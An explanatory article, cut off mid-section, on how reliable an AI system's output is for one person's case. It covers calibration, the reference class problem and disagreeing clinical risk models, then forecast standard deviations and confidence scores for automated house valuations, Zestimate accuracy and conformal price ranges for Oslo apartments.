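# Telling people how reliable an AI system's output is in their own case

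## What it means to state uncertainty about one person's case

Case-level uncertainty is a statement of how likely one output of an AI system is to be wrong, or by how much. For example, a house valuation may come with a price range, a patient's risk score with an interval, and a chatbot's answer with a remark such as "I'm fairly sure". The person who receives the output wants to know whether it holds for them. Most of the accuracy figures that developers publish do not settle this, because they are averages of how often a system was right, or how far it missed, over many past cases.

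*Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) quotes a member of a patient group for Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer. A consultant had told the family that the patient had a "70% chance of survival". The member later wondered how reliable that figure could have been "at the individual level", and thought that an interval around it might have changed the treatment. The member also accepted that some patients would rather not know, and that the figure's reliability may not matter where only one treatment exists.

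The patient in this story is the affected person, the one whom an output is about or who will bear its consequences. Someone else usually operates the system, such as a doctor who reads a risk score, a teacher who runs an essay detector, or a loan officer who sees a credit model's result. These professionals handle hundreds of cases, so a system that is right on average improves their record even when some outputs are far off. The affected person has only one case, so accuracy across other cases doesn't make up for an error in theirs. Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*, make a similar distinction in breast cancer diagnosis between the doctors who diagnose, the patients who have to understand the diagnosis, and the boards that review doctors' decisions across hospitals.

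### Calibration, discrimination and coverage

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and results. If a system marks fifty of its outputs as 80% certain and forty of them turn out right, it is calibrated at that level. Discrimination is a signal's ability to give higher confidence to right outputs than to wrong ones. For a risk model, this means giving higher risks to the people who go on to have the event. A signal can have either property without the other. Suppose a system marks every right answer "99% sure" and every wrong answer "95% sure". Anyone who knew the pattern could sort its answers perfectly, but a reader who relied on the 95% figure would accept a wrong answer every time.

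Some systems give a range or a list of possible answers instead of a single answer. The property to check for these is coverage, the share of cases in which the range or list contains the true answer. Suppose a website gives price ranges for 100 homes and 90 of them sell within their range, so coverage is 90%. Those homes might be 80 flats, of which 78 sold within range, and 20 farmhouses, of which only 12 did. Coverage over all homes, called marginal coverage, is still 90%, but coverage for farmhouses, an example of conditional coverage, is 60%. No method can guarantee coverage for each individual home without further assumptions. High coverage is also easy to achieve, since a range from zero to a billion dollars would contain every sale price.

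A true signal can also fail to distinguish one person from another. Suppose 30 of 100 people will have a heart attack within ten years, and a model gives all 100 a risk of 30%. The model is perfectly calibrated, because 30% of the people with that score will have a heart attack. Discrimination is how reliably a model gives a higher score to a person who will have a heart attack than to one who won't. Here the scores always tie, so the model does no better than a coin toss. Its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is 0.5, where 1 would mean perfect separation. Someone who didn't know how common heart attacks were could learn that from the model, but nothing that sets them apart from the other 99 people. Bhatt and colleagues note more generally that a model that always predicts the overall rate is perfectly calibrated but useless.

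Now let another model use a blood test to split the same hundred into halves. It gives 50 people a risk of 50%, and 25 of them have the event. It gives the other 50 a risk of 10%, and 5 of them do. This model is also perfectly calibrated, and its AUROC is about 0.74. The Brier score registers the gain. It averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better:

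- Everyone at 30%: (30 × 0.7² + 70 × 0.3²) / 100 = 0.21
- Two groups: (25 × 0.5² + 25 × 0.5² + 5 × 0.9² + 45 × 0.1²) / 100 = 0.17

The people in the high-risk half now know more about themselves, but what they know is still the rate of a group, only a smaller one. *Predicting Adverse Health Outcomes in Long-Term Survivors of a Childhood Cancer* warns against reading such an estimate as a particular patient's own chance of disease. A heart-disease risk of 11% means that 11 of 100 people with the same risk factors will develop the disease. Riley and colleagues point out that the wording "out of 100 people like you" already contains uncertainty, because no one can say which of the hundred the patient will be.

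### Chance and missing knowledge

Part of that uncertainty would remain even with a perfect model. This part, called aleatoric uncertainty, comes from chance or from factors that nobody recorded, and more training data of the same kind would not remove it. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) describe two patients who match on every predictor in the best possible model but have different outcomes. How much uncertainty counts as aleatoric depends on what is measured. For example, if a medical test often raises false alarms, adding data from ten thousand more patients who took it would not reduce the resulting uncertainty, but Bhatt and colleagues note that switching to a more reliable test would.

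Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's limited knowledge, and more or better data could reduce it. Thomassen, le Cessie and colleagues (2023), in *Effective sample size*, show how uneven it can be within a single study. They took records of 1,214 heart attack patients, of whom only 28 had arrived at hospital in shock, and asked for each patient how many people with identical characteristics one would have to observe directly to be as sure as the model is. If outcomes vary around their average with variance σ², the mean of *n* such people has variance σ²/*n*. Setting this equal to the variance of the model's prediction gives

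*n* = σ² / (variance of the prediction)

For the patients in shock, a simple linear model gave between 25 and 28. Telling such a patient that the prediction rests on a study of 1,214 people would be correct but quite misleading. The measure assumes that the model has the right form, so it is best read as indicating the minimum uncertainty.

Some recent medical models report both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty for each patient. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Deep Learning for Prediction of Radiation-Induced Xerostomia* (2026) describes one that predicts lasting dry mouth after radiotherapy. The software runs each patient's data through a neural network 200 times with random variation, takes the mean result as the patient's risk, and derives separate figures for aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty and possible errors in the recorded outcomes. A high epistemic figure may mean that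 the patient has unusual anatomy or some other pattern that was rare in the training data. *Before the Clinic*, a 2025 paper on design principles for healthcare AI, recommends evaluating the patient further when aleatoric uncertainty is high and making no prediction when epistemic uncertainty is high.

### The reference class problem

If a person's risk is the rate of an event in a group, somebody has to choose the group. Suppose a clinic has records of 100 past patients, 30 of whom had the event, and a new patient is 52 and smokes. Of the 40 smokers in the records, 18 had the event, which makes her risk 45%. Of the 50 patients under sixty, 10 did, which makes it 20%. Using both facts leaves only five patients, the smokers under sixty. Two of them had the event, so the estimate is 40%, but one event more or fewer would have changed it by 20 points.

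One person belongs to many groups with different event rates, so "the probability for you" depends on which characteristics someone decides to count. This is called the reference class problem. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) illustrates it with a life insurance applicant named Alice. An insurer could count her age, sex and blood pressure, and could add her weight, job, marital status and vaccination history. Counting everything leaves a group too small to support any estimate, so the insurer has to leave some characteristics out, and the data do not determine which.

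Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, traces the reference class problem to the logician John Venn, who observed in 1866 that any individual thing belongs to an indefinite number of classes. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of the problem arise both for people who define probability as a frequency and for the rival accounts, including the one that treats probabilities as degrees of belief. Barreñada and colleagues conclude that truly individual risks do not exist.

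Roth and colleagues illustrate the limits of evidence with two possible worlds. In one, every day has a 50% chance of rain. In the other, God picked the rainy days at random before time began, so each day's chance is either 0 or 100%. An observer could not tell from any record of past rain which world this is.

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, a 2026 paper on the philosophy of probability, argues that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". If a probability is just what some prediction method yields, two methods can give different values without either missing a unique true one. This may well resolve the philosophical puzzle, but it is less help to a patient who has two different numbers and must decide about an operation.

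### Equally accurate models that disagree

A patient can easily be given two different risk estimates, because two models can match on every average measure and still disagree about one person. Stern gives a small example. Six patients are at risk, and three of them will have the event. A method places two of those three in a high-risk group, together with one patient who will stay well, and puts the other three patients in a low-risk group. The event rates are two in three and one in three. There are three ways to choose the two patients who will have the event and three ways to choose the one who will stay well. This makes nine methods with identical calibration and discrimination, so those measures can't be used to choose among them. A patient who will have the event is in the high-risk group under six of the nine methods and in the low-risk group under the other three.

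Real models behave in much the same way. Stern describes a study in which Lemeshow and colleagues compared two models for predicting death in intensive care, using 11,320 patients. The models had similar calibration and discrimination, and their average predictions differed by one percentage point. But for 19.8% of patients, the two predictions differed by more than 20 points. Each model used about a dozen risk factors, only three of which were in both.

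In *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* (2019), Pate, Emsley and colleagues rebuilt QRISK2, the calculator English family doctors then used to decide whom to offer statins, and compared it with versions that used more information. For women whose risk the rebuilt calculator put at 9 to 10%, just under the 10% treatment threshold, the conventional 95% confidence interval averaged 9.1 to 9.9%. The fullest version gave 95% of the same women risks between 4.4 and 16.3%. A standard measure of discrimination rose only from 0.86 to 0.87, but this slightly understates the difference in accuracy, because the measure reflects only how well a model ranks patients against one another and barely changes when a model inflates everyone's risk. The rebuilt calculator had this fault because it ignored a fall in heart disease over the years, which was the largest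 single cause of the spread. Developers can therefore remove some of the disagreement by correcting the error.

Barreñada and colleagues tried to measure how much uncertainty remains when every reasonable choice varies at once. They trained 59,400 models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, varying the statistical method, the definitions of the measurements, the hospital that supplied the patients and the random sample. They then applied every model to the same 100 women. With 10,000 training patients and only the random sample varying, the middle 95% of the estimates for one woman spanned 0.04 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. With everything varying, they spanned 0.39. The average AUROC was 0.93 in both cases. Individual models ranged from 0.83 to 0.98, so weaker models account for some of the width, and the large training sets were synthetic copies of real records.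 These limitations probably don't explain the whole difference, and an ordinary confidence interval includes only the variation from random sampling.

Stern thinks this weakens the clinical case for using such models in decisions about individuals, but not the economic case for using them to allocate resources. Barreñada and colleagues think that if a model improves outcomes across a population, that is reason enough to base decisions on it, provided that doctors are candid about the uncertainty. They disagree largely about whether to judge the models from the hospital's position or the patient's.

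Roth and colleagues offer a partial solution. Suppose two models disagree about 200 applicants, with one predicting 60% on average and the other 30%. The group is large enough to check the predictions against outcomes. If the event happens to 66 of the applicants, or 33%, the first model's predictions are too high on average, and lowering them by 27 points makes that model more accurate. Repeating this step brings the two models' predictions closer together. In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) ran the procedure on five public datasets, including credit and criminal justice records, and found that it converged quickly, until the models' predictions were almost identical.

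The procedure guarantees that the models agree, which doesn't make them correct, and it requires both sides to accept the same data. Much of the variation in the ovarian study came from different hospitals and definitions, and the procedure would not resolve that. Roth and colleagues also imagine a man named Kasey, who belongs to the 1% of people on whom the reconciled models still differ and who gains nothing from their agreement about everyone else. They suggest sending such cases to a panel of experts or giving Kasey the more favourable prediction, which an institution can manage because such cases are rare.

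Telling people that a system's output is uncertain in their own case requires someone to identify those cases. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, propose that developers train several comparable models and record, for each person, how far the models' decisions conflict. They argue that the European Union's AI Act already requires developers of high-risk systems to report accuracy for specific persons as well as for whole datasets. Under their proposal, the information goes to the deployer, the organisation using the system, so the affected person would depend on the deployer to act on it.

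### Three questions for every signal

A conflict score, a price range and a chatbot's "fairly sure" are all meant to support appropriate reliance, which means following an output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accurate statistics do not guarantee this. Bhatt and colleagues describe how error bars in cancer staging could lead doctors to override the model every time, if the bars were so wide that many healthy patients appeared to have possible early disease. Experiments on reliance also need careful reading, because most of them pay volunteers to judge examples that have no bearing on their own lives.

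Three questions therefore apply to each signal. Is it accurate for people like this one, so that outputs marked 80% are right about 80% of the time, or 90% ranges contain the answer about 90% of the time? Does it separate good outputs from bad, or does everybody receive much the same number? And do the people who see it, whether they operate the system or are affected by the result, make better decisions than they would without it?

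## House valuations and the forecast standard deviation

An automated valuation model (AVM) is a statistical model that estimates a property's market value without an appraiser's visit. Most AVMs learn from past sales how price varies with location, size, number of bedrooms and other features, then apply that pattern to the home being valued. Developers increasingly use machine learning for this, but *Uncertainty quantification in automated valuation models with spatially weighted conformal prediction* (2023) notes that such models rarely come with a straightforward way to produce calibrated ranges for their estimates. Lenders like AVMs because they cost much less than an appraisal and return a value almost at once. Property websites publish AVM estimates for anyone to look up.

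In the early 2000s, large lenders began asking vendors of automated valuation models (AVMs) for a reliability figure with each valuation, so vendors have been supplying case-level uncertainty figures to professionals for about twenty years. The usual figure is the forecast standard deviation (FSD), the expected spread of an AVM's percentage error for a given property. If an AVM values a home at $400,000 with an FSD of 10%, the range is $360,000 to $440,000, and about 68% of homes with that FSD should sell within 10% of their estimates.

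### How vendors compute it

The calculation starts from homes that have sold. If *x* is the AVM's estimate for a home and *p* is its sale price, the error is

*v* = (*x* − *p*) / *p*

A home that the model valued at $520,000 and that sold for $500,000 has an error of +4%. One error has no spread, so the vendor has to pool many of them. Cagan (2006), in *Method and apparatus for constructing a forecast standard deviation*, a US patent application assigned to First American Real Estate Solutions, sets out a way to do this for any AVM, even one whose workings are secret. The vendor takes every home sold in an area over three or six months and runs the AVM on each, hiding that home's own sale from the model. The vendor then sorts the homes into groups, first by the raw confidence score that the AVM attaches to its valuations, then by state, county, type of property and price tier, and stops dividing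 when a group would contain too few sales. For a group of *n* homes,

FSD = √( Σ*v*² / (*n* − 1) )

A group of four homes with errors of +4%, −6%, +12% and −8% would have an FSD of √(260/3), or about 9.3%, though a real group needs many more than four homes. Each home the AVM values later gets the FSD of the group it fits.

An ordinary standard deviation measures spread around the average error, while the FSD measures it around zero. The difference matters when a model errs consistently in one direction. Cagan gives the example of nine valuations that were all too high, by between 6 and 10%. Their ordinary standard deviation is only 1.4%, which would look excellent to a lender, but their FSD is 8.6%. Consistent errors therefore don't give a biased model a small FSD. But the FSD doesn't show the direction of the bias, so the owner of one of those nine homes would get a range extending equally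 far above and below the estimate, even though all the evidence pointed to a lower price.

Cagan acknowledges that FSDs made this way are "not individually calculated", but argues that with thousands of groups they are almost indistinguishable from FSDs calculated fully for each home. This seems optimistic. The patent application proposes stating FSDs to four decimal places, as in 0.0832, or 8.32%. A standard deviation estimated from 100 sales is accurate only to within about 7% of its value, so that 8.32% could easily have come out at 7.7% or 8.9%. Larger groups would make the figure steadier, but they would also mix homes that have less in common. This is the reference class problem again, and Cagan settles it by trial. The vendor divides first by whichever attribute most consistently separates accurate valuations from inaccurate ones.

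In Cagan's data, location and price did little to predict the size of the errors. The standard deviation of the errors was 15.5% for the cheapest quarter of homes in their neighbourhoods and 15.3% for the most expensive quarter, and it hardly varied between states. The AVM's own raw score helped most. FSDs tend to be low, around 8%, where the model has found plenty of recent sales of comparable homes, and may reach 20% where such sales are scarce. A suburban house therefore tends to get a lower FSD than an isolated one, but a house with a ruined kitchen won't get a higher FSD than its well-kept neighbour if the public records of the two are the same.

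The FSD may also be less accurate for a particular owner for two reasons. It is calculated only from homes that have sold, and these may differ from the homes of owners who are refinancing rather than selling. Cagan also allows the vendor to remove or correct extreme errors before calculating the FSD. That is sensible when a clerk has left a zero off a price, but if the vendor removes an error the valuation model actually made, the FSD will be too small.

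### What a score of 90 means

Vendors often turn the FSD into a confidence score. HouseCanary, an American vendor, subtracts the FSD from 1 and writes the result as a percentage (*how are Confidence Scores and forecast standard deviation values related?*). The $400,000 home with an FSD of 10% therefore scores 90%. This score is not a probability. If the AVM's errors are normally distributed and unbiased, the estimate has about a 68% chance of being within 10% of the sale price.

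The same calculation works for any FSD. Dividing 10 by the FSD gives a number of standard deviations, and the answer is the share of a normal distribution that lies within that many standard deviations of the centre.

| FSD | 68% range for a $400,000 estimate | Score (1 − FSD) | Chance of being within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $380,000 to $420,000 | 95% | about 95% |
| 10% | $360,000 to $440,000 | 90% | about 68% |
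| 13% | $348,000 to $452,000 | 87% | about 56% |

(Strictly, an error is a percentage of the sale price and not of the estimate, so the exact limits in the middle row would be about $363,600 and $444,400. The rounder figures are the customary approximation.)

An owner who read the score as the chance that the estimate is within 10% of the price would be right about the first home by coincidence and badly wrong about the third, where the score is eight points lower but the chance is almost forty points lower. HouseCanary labels any score above 85% "High Confidence". At a score just above 85%, the FSD is nearly 15%, so the estimate has about a one in two chance of being within 10% of the price.

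The labels also differ between companies. Gordon, who directed collateral modelling at the American mortgage company Freddie Mac, wrote in *Metrics Matter* (2005) that the company gave high confidence to FSDs of 13% or less, medium to those between 13 and 20%, and low to the rest. A home with an FSD of 14% would have had medium confidence there, but would have high confidence under HouseCanary's present rule. Gordon complained that other vendors based their scores on things like the number of local properties in the calculation, which don't correspond to any particular size of error.

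Cagan's patent application also includes a "right-tail" score, the probability that the valuation is no more than 10% too high. In its example, an FSD of 10.27% becomes a score of 88. This score suits a lender, who loses money if a borrower defaults and the home is worth less than the loan. Suppose the lender advances $340,000 against the $400,000 home. If errors are normally distributed, the chance that the home would sell for less than the loan is about 7% with an FSD of 10% and about 23% with an FSD of 20%.

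The owner may well have the opposite worry, that the valuation is too low. If the lender will advance 80% of a home's value, a valuation of $400,000 allows a loan of $320,000. If the home would sell for $440,000, the owner has lost the chance to borrow another $32,000. A right-tail score doesn't count undervaluation, so an AVM that undervalued every home by a fifth would get a perfect score.

### Whether the figures match actual errors

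Gordon explains how a lender can check a vendor's FSDs. The lender runs the AVM on homes sold too recently to appear in public records, so the model can't have seen the prices. For each home, the lender draws a range of one FSD on either side of the estimate, so the width varies by home. If the FSDs are accurate, about 68% of the sale prices should fall inside their ranges. Widening the ranges to 1.28 FSDs on either side should raise the share to about 80%, and 1.65 FSDs should raise it to about 90%. The lender can use appraisals instead of sale prices, but Gordon expects them to match less closely.

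In Cagan's example of a failure, a vendor declares an FSD of 8% for a set of homes, but only 55% of the valuations turn out to be within 8% of the price. The vendor has been too optimistic, "perhaps to increase sales", and Cagan suggests 9 or 10% would have been more appropriate. (Assuming a normal distribution, the figure would be nearer 10.6%.) Cagan's method includes a check of this kind for each state and county. If errors in a county are 5% larger than the FSDs imply, the vendor multiplies every FSD in that county by 1.05. If they are smaller, the vendor may leave the FSDs unchanged.

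A vendor could pass both checks by exaggerating the uncertainty, because Gordon asks whether *at least* 68% of prices fall within range and Cagan accepts FSDs that are too large. An exaggerated FSD protects a lender from unpleasant surprises, but it is less useful to anyone trying to tell a good valuation from a poor one. Both checks also pool many homes, so they test only marginal coverage.

Independent firms such as AVMetrics run such tests, comparing AVM valuations with known selling prices for hundreds of thousands of homes, partly to corroborate the FSDs that vendors report (Kennedy, Ecker and Isakson, 2022, *AVM Testing and Evaluation Using AVM Performance Metrics*). But there seem to be few public results that would let owners check whether a vendor's FSDs have been accurate for homes like theirs. Vendors also don't all compute the same thing. Krause, Martin and Fix (2020), in *Uncertainty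 in automated valuation models*, compare ranges built from a model's past errors, as Cagan's are, with ranges derived from the model itself, and call the field "highly unstandardised in both terminology and methods".

Error figures for the Zestimate, the property website Zillow's estimate of a home's value, allow a rough test of the normal distribution on which the 68% depends. The Close's *Zillow Estimates Guide* gives a median error of 1.94% for homes on the market, and reports that 82% of Zestimates are within 5% of the sale price, 95% within 10% and 99% within 20%. These percentages must also refer to homes on the market, because the median error for other homes is above 5%. If the errors were normally distributed with a median of 1.94%, about 92% of Zestimates would be within 5% of the sale price, and only about one in two thousand would miss by more than 10%. The reported share is one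 in twenty, so large errors are far more common than a normal distribution implies.

Part of the reason may be that the national figures mix homes that are easy to value with homes that are hard to value, a difference that an FSD should reflect. Within a group of similar homes, the errors might be closer to normal. But Cagan's example also suggests that errors don't follow a normal distribution. An FSD of 10.27% would give a right-tail score of 83 or 84 under a normal distribution, whereas the patent application's table of errors gives 88. This would happen if a few very large errors inflated the FSD while most valuations were closer to the price than a normal distribution predicts. In that case, the 68% range is somewhat too wide for most owners, and it gives the few with very large errors little idea of how far off their valuation could be.

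### A common score for lenders

The mortgage industry has tried to replace the different grades and percentages with a single measure. MISMO, the standards organisation for American real estate finance, published *Automated Valuation Model Common Confidence Score Standard and Guidance* (2025) as a candidate standard in August 2025. The standard became final in April 2026, when MISMO (2026) named six providers that had put it into use: Clear Capital, Consolidated Analytics, Cotality, ICE, Quantarium and Veros.

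The Common Confidence Score is the probability that the AVM's value is within 10% of the home's true market value. Chrisman Commentary's *Turning Confidence into Clarity* (2026), a column in a mortgage newsletter, gives the example of a score of 85%. If errors are normally distributed, a home with that score has an FSD of about 7%, and HouseCanary's rule would give it a score of 93%. The $400,000 home with an FSD of 10% would get a Common Confidence Score of about 68%, compared with 90% under HouseCanary's rule.

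This score is easier to understand because it is the chance of a definite event, so readers don't need to know what a standard deviation is. It is also fairer to owners than a right-tail score because it counts valuations that are too low as well as those that are too high. A tester can easily check it by collecting all the homes that scored about 85% and counting how many sold within 10% of their valuation. The check requires no assumption about the shape of the errors, but it has to use the sale price in place of "true market value", which nobody can observe.

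But the score describes only a single band. An owner with a score of 85% doesn't learn how large the error might be in the other 15% of cases, where the valuation might be wrong by 11% or by 40%. An FSD, or better still a range, would at least give the owner an amount in dollars.

The Appraisal Institute's *MISMO's AVM Confidence Score + Upcoming Rent Control Webinar* (2026) explains that the score doesn't change the data, the mathematics or the accuracy of any AVM. A model may still have too few recent sales to learn from in rural areas and in neighbourhoods where homes seldom change hands. Homes with an unusual design, large additions or odd plots still won't fit the patterns in the data, and wrong records still lead to wrong values. The Institute represents appraisers, whose work AVMs may replace, so it has an interest in pointing out these limits, but Cagan expected large FSDs in the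 same conditions.

The Institute also warns that vendors will keep using different models and inputs, so values and scores from different products are not interchangeable. One vendor could give a home 85% and another 70%, and both could be perfectly calibrated, like the equally accurate medical models that Stern described. With a common definition, the owner can compare the two numbers but still cannot tell which to believe.

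The definition also does not ensure that a vendor's scores are true. Veros, one of the six providers, has told users to verify that a vendor's scores meet the definition before relying on them. Its valuation report now shows the common score beside the company's older one, so for the time being a lender sees two confidence figures for the same home. When the score was still a draft, MISMO (2025) said it was also developing standards for testing accuracy and fairness.

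A low score will mostly affect the owner indirectly. The Appraisal Institute expects lenders to treat it as a sign that the valuation needs a closer look, which may lead to a full appraisal. That could protect the owner from a bad estimate, but it adds some delay and usually a fee.

### What reaches the owner

The lender sees the score, but the owner may not. In the United States, applicants have a right to see valuations under Regulation B, a federal fair-lending rule, in the section that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau publishes as *§ 1002.14 Rules on providing appraisals and other valuations*. When someone applies for a loan secured by a first lien on a dwelling, which means this lender would be repaid first from a sale, the lender must give them a copy of every appraisal or other written valuation it obtains for the application. The official commentary lists AVM reports among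 these valuations. The copy is due promptly after the valuation is complete or three business days before closing, whichever comes first. The applicant may waive this deadline, but the lender must still provide the copy, even if it refuses the loan or the applicant withdraws. The lender may charge for the valuation but not for the copy.

The commentary describes a lender that finishes reviewing an AVM report on day 5, also orders an appraisal, and holds the AVM report back for 30 days until the appraisal is ready. This breaks the rule because the applicant was entitled to the AVM report promptly. So under the regulation, automated valuations count as documents in their own right.

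But it doesn't require the document to contain an FSD, a range or a confidence score. Attachments that form an integrated part of a valuation count as part of it, so if the vendor prints a score on the report, the applicant should receive the score. If the lender's report has only a value, that is all the applicant gets. The duty also applies only to first liens, and a home-equity loan on top of an existing mortgage is normally a second lien. Gordon wrote in 2005 that lenders were using AVMs mainly to streamline home-equity lending.

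Another federal rule sets quality control standards for AVMs. The Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010, required regulators to write these standards. They finalised them in 2024, according to the Mortgage Bankers Association's *MISMO Releases AVM Common Confidence Score Standard and Guidance for Industry Use* (2025), and the standards took effect in October 2025, according to ICE's *New AVM Common Confidence Score explained*. During the rulemaking, AVMetrics asked the regulators to be more specific and suggested additional guidance on a universal confidence score. MISMO's score is the industry's attempt to supply one, and MISMO (2025) presents it as "preventive self-regulation" ahead of future enforcement. The score is intended for lenders and investors, and the Chrisman column describes it as "Not consumer-facing".

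Most owners are more likely to encounter an AVM on a property website, where they see only the uncertainty the site chooses to show. Zillow's *What is a Zestimate?* describes a single value and an "estimated sales range", the span of prices for which the home could reasonably sell. The page attaches no probability to the range. An owner who sees $360,000 to $440,000 can't tell whether half of such homes sell within their range or nine in ten. If the home sells for a price outside the range, the owner can't tell whether the range was unreliable or the sale was one of the misses to be expected from a reliable one. Zillow also withholds the Zestimate when the model's uncertainty about a home is too high, but a missing estimate doesn't always indicate uncertainty, because the site may also hide the estimate for a listed home at the owner's or agent's request.

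Zillow publishes average accuracy. Firks's *How Accurate Is a Zestimate?*, an estate agent's guide for sellers in Naperville, Illinois, quotes the August 2026 figures: a median error of 1.78% for homes on the market and 7.20% for homes that are not. On a $400,000 home these come to about $7,100 and $28,800, and half of the estimates in each group miss by more. The error is smaller for listed homes because Zillow's model uses the list price, which is a good guide to the sale price. But the owners who would benefit most from a more accurate estimate are still deciding whether to sell, or what to ask, and until they list, the larger error applies to them.

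Zillow's median error has fallen greatly since 2006, when it was 13.6%, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Are Zillow's home price estimates accurate?*. It also varies by city. Clever's *Zillow Zestimate Accuracy* reported median errors for unlisted homes of 4.62% in Colorado Springs and 9.10% in Cleveland in 2025. The local figure is more informative to a Cleveland owner than the national average, but it is the same for every unlisted home in the city.

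### What publishing an estimate does to a market

An estimate can help people even when they have little idea how reliable it is. Runshan Fu, Yan Huang and three co-authors examined this in *Unequal Impact of Zestimate on the Housing Market*, published in *Marketing Science*. They initially worried that Zestimates might mainly benefit the rich because the estimates are less accurate in poor neighbourhoods.

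They used data on 4,027 properties in 140 neighbourhoods of Pittsburgh, listed between February and October 2019, to build a structural model. This is a set of equations for how sellers choose a price and decide when to accept an offer, and how buyers decide what to bid. In the model, neither buyers nor sellers know exactly what a home is worth, and the Zestimate gives both a noisy but unbiased indication of its value. The gains from the Zestimate are results of the model, because nobody observed Pittsburgh without Zillow.

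Publishing the Zestimate raised buyers' surplus (the value they get beyond the price they pay) by 5.94% on average and sellers' profit by 4.36%, according to *New Research Finds Zillow's Zestimate Reduces Uncertainty and Improves Outcomes* (2025), a release from INFORMS, the journal's publisher. Miller's *Machine Learning Algorithm That Prices Properties' Value Benefitted Market*, a summary from Carnegie Mellon University, gives slightly lower figures of 5.4% and 4.2%. The gains came mainly because sellers who were surer of their home's value waited for a buyer who really wanted it, which produced better matches.

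Poor neighbourhoods gained more than rich ones despite their less accurate Zestimates. INFORMS reports that seller profit rose by 4.78% in poorer neighbourhoods and 4.21% in wealthier ones, while buyer surplus rose by 9.09% in poorer neighbourhoods and 7.26% in wealthier ones. Both buyer figures exceed the overall average, presumably because the release leaves out middle-income neighbourhoods, where Miller puts the gain at 3.2%. People in poor neighbourhoods had been less certain of values beforehand, so they learned more even from a rough estimate. The researchers calculate that making Zestimates as accurate there as in rich neighbourhoods would raise the total surplus by another 31%.

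The results are less favorable for individual sellers. Where the Zestimate was too low, only 44% of properties still brought a higher profit. The other sellers would have liked to know that the estimate was doubtful. The model leaves out bidding wars and assumes that buyers consider one home at a time, and both simplifications could change the size of the gains.

Other studies suggest that people take the Zestimate seriously. Fu, Jin and Liu (2022) found that sellers in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh asked more when the Zestimate before listing was higher. The list price then enters the new Zestimate, so the two may be close partly because the earlier Zestimate influenced the list price. The study did not find that errors persisted through this loop. Yu (2020), in *Algorithmic Outputs as Information Source*, studied 120,482 sales and found that buyers and sellers rely more on the Zestimate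 when private information makes it harder for them to agree.

All this research measures what happens when a website publishes an estimate, not what happens when it shows how uncertain the estimate is. In the Pittsburgh model, the Zestimate helps by making people more certain. A wide range beside the value might make some of them less certain, and we don't know whether this would protect the sellers of undervalued homes or only make everyone hesitate. No published study seems to test whether homeowners understand an FSD or would decide differently if they saw one. The closest experiments put confidence scores beside predicted rents.

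## Conformal price ranges for apartments in Oslo

A lender can turn a forecast standard deviation into a 68% range only by assuming that a model's errors follow a normal distribution, and house price errors often don't. Conformal prediction instead uses the model's errors on past cases to build ranges that contain the true answer for a chosen share of new cases, whatever distribution the errors follow. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) traces the method to Vladimir Vovk and collaborators in the 1990s. *Uncertainty quantification in automated valuation models with locally weighted conformal prediction* (Hjort, Hermansen and colleagues, 2023) tested it on apartment sales in Oslo and found that ranges could have the right coverage for the city as a whole while being too wide in some districts and too narrow in others.

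### Building a range from past errors

The usual version is called split conformal prediction, because the developer splits past sales into two groups. For ranges that should contain 90% of sale prices, the steps are:

1. Train a valuation model on the first group of sales.
2. Hold back the second group, the calibration sales, so that they play no part in the training.
3. Value each calibration home with the model and record the error. The simplest error score is the gap between estimate and price, ignoring its direction.
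4. Sort the *n* errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounding up.
5. Value the new home, then subtract that error from the estimate for the bottom of the range and add it for the top.

Suppose there are 19 calibration sales, with these errors in thousands of Norwegian kroner:

20, 40, 60, 80, 110, 140, 170, 200, 230, 260, 290, 330, 370, 420, 480, 550, 640, 760, 1,150

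The position is 0.9 × 20 = 18, and the 18th smallest error is 760,000 kroner. If the model values a new apartment at 4.2 million kroner (about $380,000 at the exchange rate of late 2023), the range is 3.44 to 4.96 million. If the largest error had been 11 million kroner instead of 1.15 million, the standard deviation would have been much larger, but the range would have stayed the same because only that error's place in the order matters.

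*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains the argument about ranks that gives the 90%. When the new apartment sells, its error will bring the total to 20. If the new sale is another draw from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any position from smallest to largest among the 20. In 18 of those positions, it is no larger than the 18th smallest of the other 19, so the price falls inside the range. The probability is therefore 18/20, or 90%. Using the 17th smallest error would have given 85%, and using the largest would have given 95%. A 99% range would need the 20th smallest error in a list of 19, so the only valid range is infinitely wide. For a finite 99% range, a lender would have to hold back at least 99 sales.

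### What exchangeability requires

The rank argument depends on exchangeability, which means that the 20 sales would be just as probable in any other order. The homes can be as different as studio flats and penthouses, as long as the new home comes from the same mix as the calibration sales.

Conformal ranges can have the right coverage even when the model is inaccurate. Someone could value every apartment in Oslo at the citywide average and still get ranges with 90% coverage, but they would be several million kroner wide. Cotton (2026), in *Marginally Useful*, quotes Recht's complaint that conformal validity "almost invites you to use garbage prediction functions". Coverage alone is therefore poor evidence that a valuation is useful, and an owner should also look at the width of the range.

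Exchangeability is most likely to fail because the market changes over time. A lender who values a home today has to use errors from homes that sold last month or last year. If prices have risen by 5% since then and the model doesn't reflect the rise, more homes will sell above the top of their range, and coverage will probably drop below 90%. Refinancing causes the same problem here as it does for the FSD, because the calibration homes were all sold and refinancing owners aren't selling. In both cases, the rank argument doesn't guarantee coverage, because the new home doesn't come from the same mix of homes as the calibration set.

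### When 90% is an average of 99% and 81%

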